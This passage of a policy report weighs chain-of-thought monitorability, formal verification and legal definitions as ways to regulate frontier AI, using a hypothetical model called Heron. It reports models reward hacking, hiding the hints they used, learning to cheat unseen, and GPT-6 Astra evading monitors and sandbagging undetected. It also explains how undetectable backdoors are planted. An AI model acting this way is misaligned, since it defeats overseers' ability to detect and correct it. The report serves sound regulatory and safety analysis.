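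Even this would need agreed measures of quality, or developers could satisfy it with their weakest tools. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology start developing benchmarks for interpretability, though it concedes that this may be premature. The most useful benchmark would probably be a large, secret collection of models with hidden faults, including faults that arose in ordinary training and that developers discovered only later. Developers have records of many such cases but little reason to share them unless a regulator asks.

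## Requiring that a model's written reasoning stay readable

An expert can need several hours to read one diagram of a model's circuits, but anyone who knows English can follow most of its chain of thought. Leading models already write this text, and a developer can have another AI model (a monitor) read all of it for signs of misbehaviour. Investigators use it too. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, as saying that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

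A rule to keep a model's written reasoning readable would burden developers less than most interpretability rules, since they would only have to preserve a property their models already have.

### Why models write their reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that a model's written reasoning can be useful to an overseer because the model has to write its reasoning down on hard tasks. A standard model passes each token through its layers once, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. Suppose Heron has 100 layers. Without writing anything, it can do at most 100 steps in sequence before it has to choose a word. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can read each one back in at the bottom layer, which allows up to 100,000 steps. A long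 plan therefore has to pass through the text at some point.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't have to. Korbak and colleagues note that models caught cheating have often first written things like "Let's hack". This tendency is a weaker basis for a rule, because more training could remove it.

A model that needs to reason in writing can still leave out the incriminating parts. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read, where the plotter can still write down harmless details such as train times. Some dangerous actions may also need so little reasoning that the model would not write any down.

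### Readable, faithful and monitorable text

A chain of thought is readable if a person can follow it, faithful if it matches the computation behind the answer, and monitorable if it lets an overseer detect misbehaviour. When Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, its explanation was readable but didn't match the computation it had used. A chain of thought that includes "Let's hack" but omits most of the model's other thinking isn't very faithful, but it is easy to monitor.

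Researchers often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often made up justifications for those answers.

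Results vary widely between tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In work surveyed by *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave R1 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Under a law that required, say, 50% disclosure, the same model would therefore pass or fail depending on the hints used.

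Written reasoning that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily unfaithful. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

### Scoring monitorability

A regulator mostly needs to know whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, introduces a score for this:

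score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The first rate is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags, and the second is the share of innocent behaviour that it doesn't flag. Suppose a monitor flags 800 of 1,000 runs in which Heron misbehaves and 100 of 1,000 innocent ones. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores about 0.25.

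A monitor that misses 28% of misbehaviour but never raises a false alarm also scores 0.72, although it is much worse at catching misbehaviour. A law should therefore require developers to publish both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier measure, in which a language model grades the text for legibility and coverage. Coverage is roughly whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A clear but incomplete account would satisfy a rule that required only legibility.

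Showing a monitor a model's reasoning doesn't always help it catch violations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra read records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't said how many records the test used or why the monitor did worse. Plausible explanations in the chain of thought may have led it to overlook suspicious actions.

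The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A regulator that scores models would need to be free to choose its own monitor.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

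OpenAI added that it had seen no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. These findings are only partly reassuring, because some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chain of thought.

Astra also had much more control over its written reasoning. Researchers measure this by giving a model instructions about how to reason, such as to avoid a particular word. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The post also reports that the AI Security Institute put Astra's time horizon for maths without written reasoning at about 30 minutes, meaning that it could solve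 problems that take a person about that long. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI's staff mostly blame the decline on Astra's greater intelligence. *Astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on this explanation, because the drop was larger than earlier trends suggested. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by Pachocki and OpenAI colleagues (2026), found several causes. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture can let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call these measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

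The trend has continued since. According to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. If greater intelligence is the main cause, a law that bans particular training practices will at best slow the decline.

### What models gain by reasoning in vectors

A model can also reason by passing lists of numbers (vectors) back to itself without turning them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning or, more loosely, "neuralese". If Heron's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token it writes carries at most about 17 bits. A list of 10,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. No model uses all of that capacity, but writing reasoning down still discards a lot of information.

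In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to reason by feeding its final activations back in as its next input, in place of a word. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities, it got 97% right in about 14 steps, compared with 77.5% in about 49 steps when it wrote its reasoning out. On school maths problems it got 34% right, compared with 43% with written reasoning.

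A looped Transformer, the design OpenAI used for part of Astra, sends each token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. Kahn reports that studies, which he doesn't name, found that such models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If Heron's developer spends $200 million a year on running the model, that would save $100 million to $180 million a year. But a 2025 experiment by Jonas Geiping and colleagues suggests that looping doesn't always save computation. Their looped model had 3.5 billion weights and kept improving on reasoning tests as it looped more, but by the end it was doing as much computation as a model with 50 billion weights, so the main saving was in memory.

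These experiments are a poor guide to how much a ban would hamper frontier models, which are far larger. Developers can also preserve readability by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI found such a model can sometimes match a more powerful one and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

### Duties a law could impose

No law requires a readable chain of thought, and no bill to require one appears to have surfaced by early December 2026. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. It lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but doesn't require signatories to adopt the measure. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, November 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* summarises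 the four commitments in the White House's September accord, none of which mentions written reasoning.

The simplest duty would be to publish a monitorability score. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to do this voluntarily once good tests existed, and to consider the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its score. Other developers could use these, although a regulator would also need secret tests that nobody can train for. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all frontier developers to publish how much their models can do without written reasoning, and how that changes as the models get better at predicting text. A regulator could then at least see if the written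 reasoning was becoming less informative.

A second duty would bar developers from showing the chain of thought to graders, the programs that reward a model during training. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI has accidentally let graders see the chain of thought, and concluded that the mistake probably had little effect. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made a similar mistake, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. A law should therefore require developers to keep training records that an auditor can check, and to report accidents promptly.

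A complete ban on grading would go too far, however. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer. It doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to fool one. The training improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues also think that some supervision of reasoning might make models safer. A law could prohibit rewards for reasoning that merely looks harmless, and allow other methods if the developer shows that monitorability doesn't fall.

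A law could also require developers to report design changes that make reasoning less readable. The public learned about Astra's looped layers from a press report, and some researchers at first assumed the worst. Pachocki then said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders couldn't check this. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers explain such decisions in their system cards, but OpenAI's Joshua Achiam worries that publishing technical methods helps others build powerful models. A confidential report to a regulator or auditor would avoid most of that problem. It might also be better to keep the chain of thought itself from the public, because a company that has to show it to users will be tempted to train it to look good.

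The strictest duty would be a ban on reasoning in vectors. Taken literally, this would ban every neural network, since they all compute with vectors between words. A workable version would limit how many steps a model can take before it writes a token. If Heron has 100 layers and runs 20 of them five times and the other 80 once, it takes 180 steps, so a limit of 200 would allow it. In September, several researchers, including Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, called for developers to agree not to build models that reason mostly in vectors. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked for an industry standard with technical specifications. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats the issue as a coordination problem, because a developer that abandons readable reasoning may get similar performance for less money.

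So far, companies have made only loose promises. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that it won't accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but doesn't specify the limit. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree to limits based partly on perplexity, and not exceed them until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He didn't say what the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Such a limit could protect readable reasoning better than a ban on loops, because it would also cover ordinary models that become able to reason without writing.

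OpenAI has also agreed to some outside scrutiny. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company and test, among other claims, whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's published reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable.

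Achiam considers written reasoning too fragile a basis for long-term safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls it the best current tool and thinks losing it would be a major tragedy. They could both be right, and if so, a law should protect the text for now but not treat a clean chain of thought as proof that a model is safe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that a developer would also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. If Heron can silently solve problems that take a person half an hour, its developer would need to show that this much thought isn't enough to plan a catastrophe.

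## What can be proved mathematically about a neural network

Monitoring Heron's chain of thought can miss deception, whereas formal verification would guarantee that a property holds for every prompt in a stated range. Researchers have been proving useful properties of small networks for about ten years, but these properties are much weaker than the claim that Heron is safe.

### The verification problem

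To verify a network N, someone chooses a set of inputs X and a property P, and tries to prove that

for every x in X, N(x) satisfies P.

A single input that breaks the property disproves the claim, so verification software searches for such a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the claim.

Take a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

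y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative totals into zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The fastest method tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit could have. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the two ranges gives a maximum of 2, so this method can't prove the property. That maximum is too high because the method ignores the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. The first unit reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and the second then gives 0.

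The engineer can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit gives 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is larger, the first unit gives 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1, so the true maximum is 1 and the property holds.

The number of possible cases doubles with each added unit, because every ReLU can be on or off. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good tools therefore calculate ranges first, which often shows that a unit is always on or always off, and then consider both cases only for the remaining units.

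### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system's engineers were considering replacing its lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that would fit in 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. Testers had previously run such systems through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this couldn't rule out bad answers between the cases they tried.

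Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. The software often had to split only about 10% of the ReLUs, because the ranges determined how the rest behaved. A different property took about 110 hours of computing to prove for 41 networks, and the software ran out of time on the other four. To save time, the software used rounded arithmetic, which Katz and colleagues acknowledged does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

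The tools have since become much faster. In the latest annual competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with less than two minutes allowed for each, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Disproved | Unanswered |
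|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image generators, some with transformers | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about it. Some of the 18 questions about VGGNet16 concern changes to a single pixel, which probably leave most of its units fixed on or off.

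Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler networks of the same size because they multiply activations together and use curved functions that don't divide neatly into "on" and "off". The competition's dedicated transformer benchmark has two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers gave them only two or three layers and replaced one of the usual operations to make them easier to verify. The task is to determine whether changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range could change the label.

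Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two small transformers.

The questions studied are also narrow. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) reported that researchers had applied verification to networks of up to a million neurons, but had mostly studied whether small changes to an image could mislead them. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar focus in recent work on transformers, and proposes bounding the probability of rare unsafe behaviour instead. This is more achievable than a proof for every input, but it allows some failures, and a regulator would still have to decide which prompts the bound should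 cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores another route, using links between transformers and simpler mathematical machines that theorists know how to analyse.

Verification tools can also be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition's main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs of their positive results. A regulator should insist on proofs that a separate program can check, because otherwise it would have to trust both the developer and the developer's software.

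### Writing down what to prove

The sentence classifiers in the table show how hard it is to state a property of language. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate AI model converts each question into 30 numbers. The researchers generate rewordings of it, convert those too, and draw the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verification tool then checks whether the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

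A proof of this may not cover a rewording that nobody generated, because that rewording may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be a real failure. And the proof does not show whether converting the question into numbers preserved its meaning.

It is easy to choose the wrong property to prove, even for a network with five inputs. Katz and colleagues expected that the ACAS Xu networks would never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The software found counterexamples in 35 networks. The property was wrong, because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, which made this behaviour acceptable.

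If a law required proof that Heron "does no catastrophic harm", there would be no agreed way to write that requirement as a formula. The developer could list forbidden strings of text and prove that a simple filter blocks them, but Heron could give the same information in different words, in French or in code. Whether some text is harmful also depends on who has it. For example, an attacker could exploit a water plant using the same description of its software flaws that its engineers use to fix them.

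Whether Heron's words cause harm depends on what people and machines do with them. A complete proof that they cause no harm would therefore need a mathematical description of the world as well as the network.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) with a three-part approach. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that developers should have to supply such guarantees once a system is dangerous enough, and that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without.

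One version would put a "gatekeeper" between Heron and the world. Suppose Heron manages an electricity grid where two cables can each carry 100 megawatts, and it proposes sending 80 megawatts through one and 60 through the other. If the world model assumes that demand can rise by up to 20%, the loads could reach 96 and 72, so the verifier approves the plan. If the world model also includes the possibility that one cable fails, the other might have to carry 168, so the verifier rejects the plan.

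Both conclusions are mathematically correct, but only the second protects the grid when a cable fails. In both cases, the verifier checks only the plan, so it doesn't need any information about how Heron produced it. The guarantee's reliability depends on the accuracy of the world model.

In their 2023 paper "Provably safe systems", Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that building AI to satisfy proven requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligence can't do something that is mathematically impossible. They expected advanced AI to make this feasible soon, by writing proofs and by helping researchers turn what a network has learned into code they can verify.

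Andrew Dickson replied in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has the rules or measurements needed to model the physical world closely enough. For example, no one can calculate what a new stretch of DNA will do in a human body. Supporters can answer that a cautious rule doesn't need such a calculation, because a DNA-making machine could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list, and engineers could prove that its software does so. But the list would block much useful research, and the proof holds only if nobody tampers with the hardware. Dickson's objection is convincing for a general-purpose model like Heron but much weaker for a machine with one job.

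The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 under Dalrymple. ARIA hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

ARIA has since become less ambitious about AI governance and more ambitious about tools. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. ARIA moved £18 million set aside for training AI models into software for modelling and proof. Dalrymple has become an adviser, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann runs the programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

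The first applications will be in cybersecurity. In an interview, ARIA (2025) said that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now use the internet, which exposes them to attack. An American military research programme had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software could be meaningfully secure. ARIA hopes AI can make this verification faster and cheaper. This could make society safer from Heron, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether Heron itself is safe to release.

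The programme still covers some neural networks, particularly those that control machines. One method is to find a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the property holds. For a ball rolling in a bowl with friction, the certificate is the ball's energy. The energy keeps falling until the ball stops, so one can prove that the ball will eventually settle without calculating its path. For a network that stabilises a drone, AI can search for a similar quantity, and a small trusted program can check it. The method works well when everyone agrees what "stable" means.

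### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest developer might build a model that defeats inspection. Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a model that screens loan applications, and the contractor wants to be able to get any application approved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, shows how the contractor could do this.

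One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The contractor adds a step that looks for a valid signature hidden in unimportant details, such as the pennies in an applicant's reported income. The model approves any application that contains one and otherwise works normally. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to detect the added step, and the chance of doing that by luck is too small for any feasible amount of testing to help. An inspector with the weights might spot it, though.

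A second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works with certain simple training methods that fill part of the network with random numbers and train only the rest. The contractor chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, is too hard for any computer.

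This also limits verification. A sound tool can't certify that the backdoored model resists small changes to its inputs, because it doesn't. For models of this kind, a sound tool that is also fast can't certify the honest model either, because that would distinguish it from the backdoored one, which is impossible by the theorem.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That conclusion is too broad for frontier models, because the result about inspectors who have the weights covers particular training methods, and developers train language models differently. In 2024, however, Andis Draguns and colleagues built a related backdoor from transformer components, designed so that even someone with the weights couldn't work out how to trigger it. Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem also assumes a malicious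 trainer and doesn't address accidental faults.

A regulator could still stop the contractor from choosing the random numbers by requiring developers to take them from a public source and keep records that let an auditor repeat parts of the training. Researchers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, for example by slightly changing the model's inputs or outputs. An honest developer could also design a model so that it comes with a proof. Because the theorem makes it harder to rely on inspectors to find faults, it strengthens the case for making developers supply the evidence.

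### Turning explanations into proofs

Interpretability could make some proofs shorter. Suppose a small transformer has to name the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove its accuracy would be to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

Jason Gross and colleagues found a method that needs less computation for tasks of this kind in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They began with an explanation, roughly that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. They could then check how much more the model attends to the larger number in each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs, and calculate how much everything else could interfere. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the model's weights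 and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach.

Better explanations gave better guarantees for the same amount of computation, and a poor explanation can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one. This would help a regulator who suspects a developer has chosen the most innocent of several explanations. The developer would have to turn its explanation into a proof, and the strength of the proof would show how much of the model's behaviour the explanation accounts for.

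The main obstacle is the part of the network that no explanation covers. Suppose 1,000 small unexplained effects could each shift Heron's output by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, typically totaling about 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which gives a total of 10. In a large network, these allowances can grow until the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, but such estimates would be least reliable for a model that misbehaves only in rare cases.

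Later work has improved on the method. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues studied small networks, with one hidden layer, that had learned a type of abstract arithmetic. They used their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, about three times faster than by trying every input. Explanations from earlier research had seemed plausible but gave no useful guarantee. The method can therefore expose a weak explanation, but nobody has applied it to a model close to Heron's size.

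### When AI systems write the proofs

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved several problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it, so a regulator could accept a proof from an AI system it doesn't trust, including a proof about Heron that Heron helped to write.

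AI is already improving verification tools. Two researchers wrote Vibecheck with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, scoring 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and beating tools that specialists had developed for years. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect answers from it in the main track.

But better tools can't prove that a network has a property it lacks. The winning tool disproved 662 of the 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers, although the researchers had trained those networks to resist rewording. If Heron can deceive its overseers, no AI will find a proof that it can't. AI also can't make every true property easy to prove. Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion in the number of cases to check in the worst instances. AI may find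 shortcuts for many practical cases, but nobody knows whether they exist for a model with a trillion parameters.

AI also makes the specification more important. Ammann writes that as proofs become easy to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and check. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list, but specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification. Most programmers would notice this mistake, but a similar one would be harder to spot in a specification for Heron, which could run to thousands of pages and be partly written by Heron.

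Regulators would also have to confirm that a proof applies to the model on sale. Ammann notes that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question and not another. Like a test record, a proof goes out of date when the developer retrains Heron.

For now, AI-written proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around Heron than for Heron itself. A developer could try to prove that the program controlling Heron's permissions never grants it access to an outside network. That requirement can be stated in one sentence, and the proof would hold even if Heron tried to escape, provided that the hardware works as assumed and no person lets Heron out.

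## Writing a legal definition of an interpretable or verified model

If Heron's developer proved that the permissions program never opens an outside connection, it could advertise Heron as "verified" without having proved anything about the model's weights. A law that requires verified models has to specify whether such a proof is enough. "Interpretable" can be read just as loosely, because the developer could publish a diagram of how Heron adds two numbers and claim that this meets an interpretability requirement.

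### What an enforceable definition has to settle

The diagram explains a single output. A legislature might instead want people to understand the model (the weights) or the system, which also includes the software and instructions around the model. It has to choose one of the three and state a claim about it that an examiner can check. "Heron is interpretable" is too vague to check, but an examiner could test the claim that the developer has found the features that make Heron refuse requests about nerve agents.

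The definition also needs to say who must be able to understand the explanation, since a list of features that satisfies a researcher would mean nothing to a job applicant. It needs a measure, such as the share of refusals that stop when the examiner suppresses those features, and a threshold, such as 90%. It must also say who runs the test, because results from the developer's own staff deserve less trust than results from an outsider who chose the prompts.

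Drafters can easily forget to say how a definition applies once the model changes. SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how hard such changes are to handle. In its June 2024 version, a developer stayed responsible for copies of its model that other people had fine-tuned (trained further), unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such copies, citing OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

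A rule that requires a new test only after heavy retraining would therefore miss changes that matter. Repeating every test after each small edit would be impractical, but a law could require a short version of the test after any change to the weights, and the full test if the short version's results differ from earlier ones.

### The AI Act's wording

The EU AI Act's main explanation duties cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for the businesses that use it (deployers) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A company whose system has no such ability could argue that this requirement doesn't apply. The article takes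 effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. The version of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu from before the July 2026 amendments gave August 2026 as the starting date.

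Suppose a company uses Heron to rank 200 job applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The company could tell the applicant in 60th place that software ranked her on experience and qualifications and that the recruiter interviewed only the first ten. This explanation would cover Heron's role and, if true, the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer group, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. By that standard, "experience" is too vague, because she can't object to a career gap being held against her unless she knows that it was.

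The Act regulates the hiring system, but most of the difficulty comes from the model inside it. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on the requirements for hiring software that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The company that builds the software must show that the software meets the requirements, but may need technical information that only the model's developer has. A mandate for frontier models would place the duty on the developer, which has the weights but may not know how the hiring software uses the model.

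### "Meaningful information" in the Court of Justice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

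An expert working for the Austrian court thought a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically should get the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) instead calls for something easier to read. The firm that assessed her must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she can see.

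"Actually applied" requires a faithful explanation, and the Court added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from giving one. If Heron decided on phone contracts by itself, nobody could state the principles it applied, and any explanation it generated might be false. But the operator could resubmit a customer's application with her income raised in steps of €100. If Heron refused her at €1,900 a month and accepted her at €2,000, the operator could tell her so without understanding Heron's internals.

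This works only if Heron's answers are stable. If changing "I work as a nurse" to "I am a nurse" reverses the decision as often as an extra €100 does, the income figure is misleading. The Court was considering a credit-scoring firm, so it is unclear whether such comparisons would be enough for a language model. The comparisons would help the customer, but they wouldn't show a regulator of frontier models whether Heron deceives its overseers.

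### Definitions from standards bodies

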